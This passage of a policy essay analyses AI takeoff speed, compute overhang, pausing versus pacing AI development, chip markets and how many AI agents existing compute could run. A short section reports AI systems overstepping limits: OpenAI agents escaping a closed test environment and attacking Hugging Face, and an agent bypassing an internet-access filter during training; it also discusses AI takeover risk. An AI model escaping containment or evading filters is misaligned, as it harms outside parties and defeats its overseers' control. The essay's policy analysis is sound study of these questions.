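The case for gradual change challenges the sudden-release argument's premise that AI will affect society faster than institutions can adapt. A developer could run a highly capable new system on every chip in the world within a month, but an insurance company would still have to work out which decisions to trust it with, and a regulator would still have to approve the company's choice.

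In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan qualified their case for gradual change in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, by separating AI's effects on work from its misuse. Slow adoption holds back the effects on work, but misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For example, someone with stolen passwords and a good hacking model can attack without training staff or introducing new procedures.

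To protect against misuse, they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is computer security, which survived the first internet worms and later automatic tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and repairing it faster, rather than by restricting computers. But the early years were rough, and teenagers took down some of the biggest commercial websites.

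Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default. They name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. So they mainly recommend that society adapt as it goes, rather than predict that it will.

They even describe a small version of the sudden-release argument. They warn that if governments rely mainly on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could cause instability. They therefore favor investing in resilience now, since open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only months. They are concerned with who could build a model and say little about how many copies would run, but cheap training and plentiful chips would each make the other more dangerous.

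### What would count against them

By Christiano's definition, the gradual view would be wrong if world output doubled in one year without first having doubled over four years. By then it would be too late to prepare. An earlier warning sign would be a system close to human level across most work while economic growth remained ordinary, since he expects weaker systems to have transformed the economy by that point. He also said an argument could change his mind if it were about as strong as the case that nuclear weapons would bring a sudden jump in destructive power.

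Davidson gave no single test of his forecast, and he assigned probability to transitions lasting anywhere from weeks to more than 20 years, so almost any speed would be consistent with it. His framework is easier to challenge, because it assumes that capabilities track effective compute. A method that produced much more capable AI from far less compute, without a series of smaller improvements before it, would contradict that assumption. It would be hard to tell when the transition had begun because, as Davidson conceded, the share of tasks AI could do is not easy to measure.

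In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 won them supporters, since one model release reveals almost nothing about how AI spreads. They also remarked that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, a warning that applies to their own view too. Effects on ordinary work across the economy within months of a single advance would be the clearest evidence against slow deployment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, claims that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed. Those predictions concern what AI can do, so their failure would leave the argument about adoption mostly intact.

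The economy has looked normal so far. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan welcomed the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth had been average, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed exposed to AI. This fits slow deployment well, but it also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that world output will stay on trend until AI abruptly ends it. Of these writers' views, only Christiano's requires growth to speed up well before the most powerful systems arrive.

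## The case that pausing makes the later jump larger, and the replies

Some people who prefer gradual change oppose a pause in AI development. They worry that chip factories would keep working through the pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Within a few weeks, society would then get the progress that would otherwise have been spread over the whole pause. They think it is safer to keep training and releasing AI steadily, so that the most capable systems always use a large share of the available chips.

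### A reason to hurry

The first prominent version of this argument is in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because it gives people time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and write rules. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, and that progress from there to much stronger systems could be slow or fast. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow progress, partly because it was likely to mean "less of a compute overhang".

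Readers disagreed about what that meant. One objected that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up training, which looks like a large overhang. Another thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, chips would be so good that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that AGI can take ten years in two ways: researchers work on it the whole time, or they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Only the second is a pause, and Altman didn't distinguish between them. He was still open to some limits, and suggested in the same post that leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute used for new models.

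Later writers applied the argument to pauses. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims that a moratorium on large training runs leads directly to a larger compute overhang. It also considers whether time is more valuable during the climb to powerful AI than before it. If so, hurrying now to make that climb slower would be worthwhile.

Nick Bostrom restated the worry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), as one of more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, he wrote, lifting the pause could bring "explosive advances" before the world has had a chance to learn from weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern them. He also listed the risk that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.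 He advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down briefly at the end, when there is a real system to test.

### Two conditions, and an example

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman considers a pause that caps the compute developers may use in a training run. He argues that it would backfire only if developers escaped the cap suddenly, because the government dropped it or they found a way around it, and could then catch up to roughly where they would have been without it.

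A cap could end suddenly if the law expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a rival country's progress led the government to repeal it out of fear. Stein-Perlman thought a sudden end was plausible but far from inevitable, and he advised policymakers to plan for it, for example by raising the cap gradually. A cap at a fixed size also becomes harder to enforce as the number of chips grows.

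He described two extreme cases for the second condition. In one, developers immediately return to the run size they would have reached without the cap. In the other, they resume their old pace and stay behind by the length of the pause.

Suppose a developer's chips grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 36 per cent a quarter, and its largest training run normally grows at the same rate. The run at the start has size 1, and the pause lasts a year. In the third column, the developer returns to full size at once. In the fourth, engineers need to learn from intermediate runs, so each quarter's run can be at most twice the size of the last one.

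| Months since the pause began | No pause | Pause, then full size at once | Pause, then at most a doubling each quarter | Pause, then the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 (pause ends) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 3.4 |

If the developer can scale at once, its largest run grows 3.4-fold in one step, compared with 36 per cent in an ordinary step. If it has to scale up through successive doublings, it catches up six months after the pause ends. It then fits 18 months of growth into six, three times the normal pace, though outsiders would see three successive models along the way. If it resumes growing at the old pace, there is no jump.

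How much a 3.4-fold jump in compute matters depends on how much compute improves AI models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines models' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Within two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each doubling of training compute multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor, which was about the same in both families. The paper also estimates that each year's improvements in methods have about the same effect as a 3.5-fold increase in compute.

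If researchers kept improving methods at that rate during the pause, the first run after it would have about 12 times (3.4 × 3.5) the effective compute of the last run before it. That estimate is probably too high, since researchers need compute to test new methods, and in the paper's model slower growth in compute slows everything in proportion. On a logarithmic scale, a 3.4-fold jump covers about an eighth of the 10,000-fold gap in Davidson's model, and a 12-fold jump covers a little over a quarter. Five years of 3.4-fold growth a year would multiply chips by about 450 and cover two-thirds of the gap, so the worry applies much more to long pauses than to short ones.

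Long pauses also make catching up harder. Stein-Perlman thought that a training run of 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the size of Grok 4's, would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he didn't know how much better. Good models also help developers build better ones, because they bring in revenue, investment, staff and useful data, and help with research. A paused developer would have less of all of these.

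Investors may also limit how quickly developers scale up after a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are likely to want to fund increases of about tenfold at a time, rather than a thousandfold at once, so that they can see the returns before continuing. The gap left by a one-year pause is well within one such step, so developers could close it in a single run, but the gap left by a five-year pause would take about three steps, and they would probably have to close it in stages.

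### Has it happened to other technologies?

Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and answered the title's question "No". He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from 21 AI Impacts case studies and a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Where a graph had roughly that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, had caused the pause, and whether a better input had caused the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

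The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stalled again. Heninger added that few people put much money into the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner and smoothed out the jump.

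Progress in optical cables slowed and then caught up quickly, but nothing external had held it back. The slowdown came because the fourth generation of cables needed three changes at once, where most earlier generations had needed one. Alcohol did face an external restriction, since the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved. Heninger found no usable figures on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

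A reader of the LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, proposed navies as an example. After the First World War, the great powers agreed at the Washington Naval Conference to limit their battleships, while aircraft went on improving. After the limits ended and war came, the United States, which had started with seven large aircraft carriers, built 27 more. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many navies and found something like a catch-up for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for any other great power. The blogger behind Naval Gazing then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, at some points by about a factor of ten. Another commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the United States built the carriers because it was at war. Given these two objections, the naval example is very weak evidence either way.

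Heninger offered three explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, biologists accepted a temporary ban on some genetic engineering experiments, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. A ban also drives away investors and trained people, and the people are slower to return. Finally, a technology's inputs may stop improving if their main customer leaves the market. The development of jet engines didn't depend on record-breaking cars, but AI is a major market for Nvidia's chips and the only one for Google's TPUs.

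These explanations are more useful than the count of graphs. Very few of the technologies had both a pause imposed from outside and an input that kept improving fast, so finding no examples among them is weak evidence. A reader commenting at AI Impacts raised a sharper objection, that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

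Heninger's third explanation also depends on what the pause covers. A ban on all AI would destroy much of the demand for chips. If only large training runs were banned, developers could still sell access to their existing models, so chip purchases would probably slow but not stop. A surplus is therefore most likely under a ban on training alone.

Heninger concluded only that nobody should treat a jump as the default outcome. He thought progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all.

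### The replies

The most direct reply is to limit chips as well as training. Stein-Perlman noted that the worry about a larger later jump doesn't apply to policies that raise the cost of compute or slow the spread of ideas, because neither leaves unused capacity behind. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that rival countries could cut their compute by matching amounts, which would also help them check on each other, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He prefers a moratorium to a pause.

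Supporters of slowing down now take the surplus seriously. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project concedes that an international agreement could leave "dry tinder", a large stock of compute that nobody is using to improve AI, and that a very fast takeoff could follow once the agreement dissolved. The group's international proposal, Plan A, tries to keep control of the chips themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, American and Chinese auditors would inspect each other's data centres, and auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips also went to inspected sites. The United States could then be confident of seeing what at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were doing.

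Inspection doesn't reduce the number of chips, though, so if the agreement collapsed, the chips would remain without auditors. For that reason, the AI Futures Project also proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the chips would be destroyed if the agreement ended. This would be drastic, and a government that had just left a treaty would have strong reason to protect its data centres.

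Another reply is that racing ahead to keep chips fully used also pays for more chips, because developers buy them with the money that new models earn or promise to earn. Altman became the standard example. Epoch AI describes his attempts to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, less than a year after he had argued in 2023 that haste would reduce the overhang. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out the contradiction, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, call the 2023 argument an excuse that the building programme showed to be hollow.

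Altman's motives don't settle whether the argument is sound. Someone who believed it could answer, as supporters of gradual change do, that chips already running good AI leave little surplus. But the objection does show that while racing reduces the danger from a surplus, it also builds a larger stock of chips, which increases the danger if a new method turns up anyway and can use them.

The remaining reply is that a pause gains time even if a jump follows. In the example above, the paused developer never overtakes the one that didn't pause. It reaches the same size of run later or, in the worst case, on the same date. A pause could leave the world with more capable AI at some date than it would otherwise have had only if it changed the direction of research. Developers who could not train larger models might work on getting more from each unit of compute, and those methods would then multiply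 the effect of the larger runs when they came. Stein-Perlman doubted this because he saw no reason why developers would have been neglecting such improvements before.

Two years of progress spread over two years may well be safer than a two-year pause followed by the same progress in a rush, because researchers could study each model and governments could respond to it. Stein-Perlman counted this in favour of smooth progress and thought time was most valuable when AI is close to the dangerous level. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and that growing stronger AIs as soon as possible doesn't solve this. They think some of the work must be done in sequence and that extra models can't speed it up. The two sides disagree about whether safety research needs the newest models or mostly needs time, and data on the growth of the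 chip stock can't resolve this.

### OpenAI's training holds in 2026

OpenAI stopped training in 2026, though for other reasons. In July about 1,200 of its agents escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused work on its next model, Astra, and its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward.

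The August holds were short. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it was about to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause testing, other training and all tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

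Neither hold can test whether pauses lead to jumps. At 3.4-fold growth a year, two weeks add about 5 per cent to a developer's chips, and even three months would add only 36 per cent. Other developers kept training, and OpenAI's chips could go on serving customers. A stronger model afterwards would be weak evidence that the pause had caused a jump. A real test would require a leading developer to stop training for about a year while its stock of chips kept growing, and a comparison of its first models afterwards with those of rivals that had carried on.

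### Slowing down without stopping

By the autumn of 2026 the proposals had largely moved from pausing to "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for pacing rather than a moratorium, with independent evaluators inside each company as the first step.

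Slowing growth leaves a smaller gap to close than stopping it, but an agreement to slow down could still end suddenly. Holland & Knight warns that authorities could treat a pact between AI companies as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A court could void a voluntary pact, which would be much like one of the sudden endings Stein-Perlman describes.

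A national policy has a similar weak point. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and it recommends that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. That is sensible strategy, but it would mean lifting the limit quickly at a dangerous moment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to think that moment might not come soon. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones.

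Most of the recent proposals would limit how companies divide their compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research, then encouraging companies that cross one to move resources to safer work, though they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues for limiting research compute rather than pausing, because pauses don't give the most time at the capability levels where time matters most.

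Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, gave the idea its most concrete form in November. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable, and publish the shares after an independent auditor had checked them. It would then move compute away from capabilities research. They illustrate this with an invented company:

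| Use of compute | Before | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a runaway period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

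In one sense the plan would avoid a stock of unused compute, because the chips keep working, and society gets more practice with existing models while it waits. But the chips' owner could switch them back to capabilities work. If the company in the example went back to its old division, it would multiply its capabilities compute by 3.4, the same factor as the year of chip growth in the earlier example. Going from the 15 per cent cap back to 64 per cent would multiply it by more than four.

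Growth in the company's compute during the capped year makes the later jump larger in absolute terms. Suppose the company has 100 units of compute before the cap and uses 64 of them for research. If its stock grows 3.4-fold while the cap is in force, research would end the year with 51 units, fewer than before the cap. Lifting the cap would raise that to 218.

But research compute takes time to turn into better AI. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models the rate at which methods improve as research effort divided by a difficulty that rises as methods get better. A company coming out of a slow year has made fewer of the easier discoveries, so the same effort should bring faster progress than it would have without the cap. If its methods were half as good as they would otherwise have been, and difficulty rose in proportion to quality, the same effort would improve them twice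 as fast at first. On this model, the company catches up through fast progress that slows as the gap closes. That progress could still be too fast for a government to respond to if the new compute, and the AI systems running on it, did much of the research.

The published compute shares would at least give some warning. If an auditor checked them every month, outsiders would learn within weeks that a company had moved half its compute back to capabilities research. But a rival would see the same figures and might move its own compute back first.

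## How much compute could be diverted, and how much work it could do

How much of the world's compute a breakthrough could use depends on who controls the chips, what they are being used for, and how fast their owners could switch them to other work. Nobody publishes a figure for divertible compute. Idle chips seem the obvious source, but the evidence on them changed direction within six months during 2026.

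### The shortage in spring 2026

In spring 2026 developers could not serve everyone who wanted their best models. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and gave them incentives to work at other times, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The rental price of an H100 rose by about 30 per cent.

Epoch AI expected the shortage of computing power to get worse. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the total for all providers was estimated at about 5 billion. Both figures were growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens grew 3.4-fold. If both trends held, demand would almost triple relative to supply in a year.

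The comparison is rough, because a token in a search summary may come from a small model and take very little compute, while a token from one of the largest models working through a long program takes far more. Epoch AI calculated that a single generation of Nvidia chips could have handled every token the world was using if the prompts were short or of medium length. It expected the shortage to affect mainly long prompts, which agents need.

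### Chips without power

Ed Zitron, a journalist and persistent critic of AI spending, thinks there is a large surplus of uninstalled chips despite the shortage. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) argued that cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips speculatively and then take years to install them. He estimates that warehouses hold over $200 billion worth of chips.

Zitron's best evidence concerns Microsoft. A source gave him data on about 2.2 million Microsoft chips, worth around $50 billion and drawing just under 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of the company's 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity centred on AI chips. The two figures agree well, so they are a useful check on how much AI compute Microsoft was running, though Zitron had not been able to confirm that his data included chips set aside for OpenAI. They don't show how many more chips Microsoft had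 bought but not installed.

The $200 billion is also less surprising given how long chips take to install. At Microsoft's average of about $23,000 a chip, it would buy close to 9 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 12 million were running, if installation takes two quarters. That leaves 8 million still to enter service, worth about $180 billion at the same price. An industry that triples its stock of chips in a year will always have many waiting to be installed. Zitron makes the stronger claim that chips stay uninstalled for years, which Microsoft's numbers can't establish.

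Some chips do sit unused for lack of electricity. Zitron quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on chips "sitting in inventory" that the company could not plug in. *SpaceX cerca GPU NVIDIA GB300 per Grok*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports that Amazon bought about €4.3 billion of Nvidia racks in October 2026 and had no power infrastructure to run them, though this is a single report.

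Chips in warehouses add nothing to a sudden release of compute, because neither new nor old methods can run on them until they are installed. Once the data centres are ready, these chips let the running stock grow quickly.

### Falling rents in November

By late November, people were talking about too many chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", using "overhang" in a fifth sense to mean chips that sellers can't rent out or sell at the old price.

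The clearest case was SpaceX, which uses chips in its data centres for its own model, Grok, and rents them out to Anthropic and Google. It cut the hourly rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation, from $15 or more to between $10 and $12. Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX offered those to new tenants at about $5 an hour, when the going rate was $6.53. Neither company had confirmed the lease decision.

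Multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had also dropped by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks, according to an executive cited in *AI算力市場變天？*, from the Taiwanese site NOWnews. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy. Some AI start-ups had rented too much compute and were trying to resell it, according to *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網. Chip companies' share prices fell too.

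All this was small in scale. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so Anthropic's 50,000 chips came to about 0.3 per cent of the compute running at the end of 2025. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) shows that rents on one Blackwell chip, the B200, had fallen about 9 per cent from their early-November peak but were still 48 per cent above their late-August level.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip market, found in December that contract rents on Nvidia's B300 and GB300 had fallen 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. It denied that demand was weakening. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), the firm said that large buyers had locked nearly all new capacity into contracts of up to five years for most of 2026, so the few remaining short leases traded at distorted prices. With new data centres due in 2027, it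 said, short-term trade was picking up again at lower prices. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research took a similarly mild view of SpaceX's price cut, saying it only brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

In early December 2026, small clusters and older chips were getting cheaper, but large, well-connected clusters of new chips were still scarce. Overall, rents were 20 to 70 per cent higher than a year before, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. None of this suggests that a large share of the chips in service was idle.

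### Busy chips can move too

Elon Musk gave a small example of diversion that same week, when he announced that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s from other companies to answer Grok's users. SpaceX could then use every chip it had not rented out at Colossus 2, its own giant data centre, for training. He wanted only chips that were already running. The plan would move some chips at Colossus 2 to training from work he valued less, so none had to be idle beforehand.

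Any new use that paid better could claim busy chips in the same way, unless a contract stood in its path. An idle chip is only the cheapest kind to move, and some idle chips can't move at all:

| Where the chip is | Idle? | Who could switch it to a new method, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| In a warehouse, waiting for power | Yes | Nobody, until the data centre is ready |
| In a developer's cluster, between training runs | Yes | The developer, within days |
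| Running a developer's experiments | No | The developer, within days |
| Serving a developer's customers | No | The developer, if it accepts lost revenue and broken promises |
| Rented out on 90 days' notice | No | The tenant within days, the owner after about three months |
| Rented out for five years | No | The tenant within days, the owner only by buying the tenant out |

These times are rough and assume that the new software is ready to run. OpenAI used half of its compute for R&D in 2025, and could have diverted that half without disrupting service to customers. A leading developer could therefore plausibly switch half of its own chips to the new software within weeks. To switch half of the world's chips, dozens of companies would have to make the same decision, and most of them would not have the method.

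### What slows a switch

Contracts slow down outsiders far more than the big developers. Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's capacity through 2029, and as the tenant it can change what it runs there without asking for more chips. SpaceX must give 90 days' notice to take the chips back. A small laboratory that found a better method would face the full delay in getting chips. Epoch AI estimates that anyone can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips almost immediately, but that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. For smaller rentals, Google's cloud takes reservations from six hours to three days ahead. In early December a buyer could book 20,000 GB300s, with delivery from February. The method would reach a million chips fastest if a company that already had them bought it or otherwise obtained it.

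Memory limits which chips can run a given model. Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, takes up 500 gigabytes even in a compressed form. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them can fit the model with 140 gigabytes to spare. The server also has to store working data for each user's conversation. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens this takes about 4.5 gigabytes, which leaves space for roughly 30 such users. A newer GB200 rack holds 13.4 terabytes, which is ample room for both. If a method needed a model ten times larger, most older chips couldn't run it unless their owners linked many servers together.

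Links between chips matter most for training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, whereas running a finished model needs only one server or rack. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim that rents were falling for blocks of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk sells access to both, so he has an interest in saying that some rents are rising, but the claim makes technical sense. The chips that were easiest to get in late 2026 could run many copies of a new system but would have been poorly suited to training one.

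Chips that are already running have electricity and cooling, so the power constraints that hold back new chips would not prevent diversion. Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years, and even the first Colossus, which Epoch AI calls astonishingly fast, took 122 days. In the first few weeks after a breakthrough, nearly all the compute available for it would therefore have to be diverted from other work.

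The delay from software is the hardest for outsiders to estimate. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 make up about 40 per cent of supply. The rest includes older Nvidia chips and Google's and Amazon's quite different designs, and engineers would have to rewrite and tune a new method for each.

### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI's model of inference gives the best public estimate of what the chips could produce if their owners diverted them. It assumes that all 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 are running Kimi K2.6. The chips sit in racks of 72, and each rack works as a single machine.

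A rack answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once and stores the intermediate results. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading those results and the model's parameters from memory for each token. Both stages involve calculating and moving data in and out of memory. The rack can calculate for one group of users while it moves data for another, so the slower of these two operations limits its speed.

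Take a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, with B users sharing a GB200 rack. Calculation takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. The 500 gigabytes of parameters take 0.87 milliseconds to read from memory, and the rack has to read them again for each of the 1,000 tokens, which comes to about 869 milliseconds. All the users share that cost, however many there are. Reading the notes adds half a millisecond per user. The time for one round of answers, in milliseconds, is therefore:

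time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

A rack with one user spends nearly all its time fetching parameters and generates about 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 users, fetching data and computing each take about 1.3 milliseconds for every round of one token per user, and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users doesn't increase the total output, so each user gets fewer tokens a second.

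Real machines do worse. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a close relative, and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated calculating speed and 30 per cent of their rated speed in moving data, with a delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, wins some of that back. The estimate ends at about 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack. There were 27,000 of those and 21,000 of the faster GB300 racks, which gives the first row below:

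| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output tokens per second, all racks | Simultaneous streams at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Roughly 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed users find acceptable. Making the prompt 16 times longer cuts the output by a factor of 40, because the work of relating each token to all the others grows with the square of the prompt's length.

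The first row is probably the least reliable. Before the fitting, Epoch AI's formulas predicted speeds that were on average five times those measured in tests, though the error was smaller for the fastest runs. No test of these models used hardware close to the size of a full rack. The count also includes every rack sold, even any still waiting for power, but it leaves out about 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. If the omitted chips did as much work per unit of compute, the totals would be two and a half times larger.

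### A stream is not a worker

The 570 million streams are not equivalent to 570 million workers, because the number of streams one person uses varies widely and people still have to decide what to ask for and check the results. A stream running day and night at 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI collected two figures for heavy use in offices. Meta's 85,000 employees averaged about a million output tokens a day each, or a third of a stream. Apple lets some engineers spend $300 a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (just under two streams) or 25 million from Kimi K2.6 (about eight streams).

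A more direct attempt to count workers is 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post from early 2026 on a personal blog. It defines a digital employee as an agent that produces 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It then estimates how many the world could support by three routes:

| Route | Main assumptions | Digital employees |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6 million H200-equivalents, 60 per cent of them on inference, eight chips supporting 15 agents | 6.8 million |
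| Revenue | $90 billion a year paid to AI providers, at the prices of leading models | about 8 million |
| Electricity | 10 gigawatts for inference, 650 watts per agent | 15.4 million |

The three estimates agree more closely than their assumptions justify. The chip-based estimate counts agents all working at the same moment, while the revenue-based estimate counts a month's worth of tokens. If agents worked 40-hour weeks in shifts, as the definition allows, the same chips could support about four times as many, or nearly 30 million. The blog's figure of 6 million chips is also at most half of the 12 to 16 million that Epoch AI estimates are running.

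At 100 tokens a second, Epoch AI's racks would support 5 million agents with the longest prompts, 60 million with medium ones and 200 million with short ones. The blog's 6.8 million is near the bottom of that range, even though it covers every kind of chip, because it assumes a low speed per chip. It starts from 375 tokens a second at peak and halves that to leave spare capacity for busy hours. Epoch AI's figures imply about 150 a second with the longest prompts, 1,800 with medium ones and 5,900 with short ones. Agents read long histories, which favours the low end. But they reread mostly the same history at each step, and a server can store its earlier processing of that history instead of repeating it. The blog assumes this rereading takes no compute, while Epoch AI, which models each request as a single exchange, counts it in full. The truth is somewhere between, and a few million to a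 few tens of millions of agents is a fair estimate for the stock of chips at the end of 2025.

Even then, an agent may do more or less than a person. The blog's estimate that one could produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as somebody working without AI is the author's judgement, not a measurement. On OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary desktop software, the best agent succeeded 72.7 per cent of the time and people 72.4 per cent. But agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and later steps could take three times as long as early ones. A worker also has to know what the job is, which tokens per second don't measure.

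The blog compares its 6.8 million agents with a billion knowledge workers, a ratio of 0.7 per cent. On that comparison, the existing stock of compute could not replace the world's office workers in a month, whatever new method was discovered. The effect on a single field could be larger. There are about 30 million software engineers, so the agents would be nearly a quarter as many, and an AI developer could put all of its agents on one task.

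### What a tenfold saving would add

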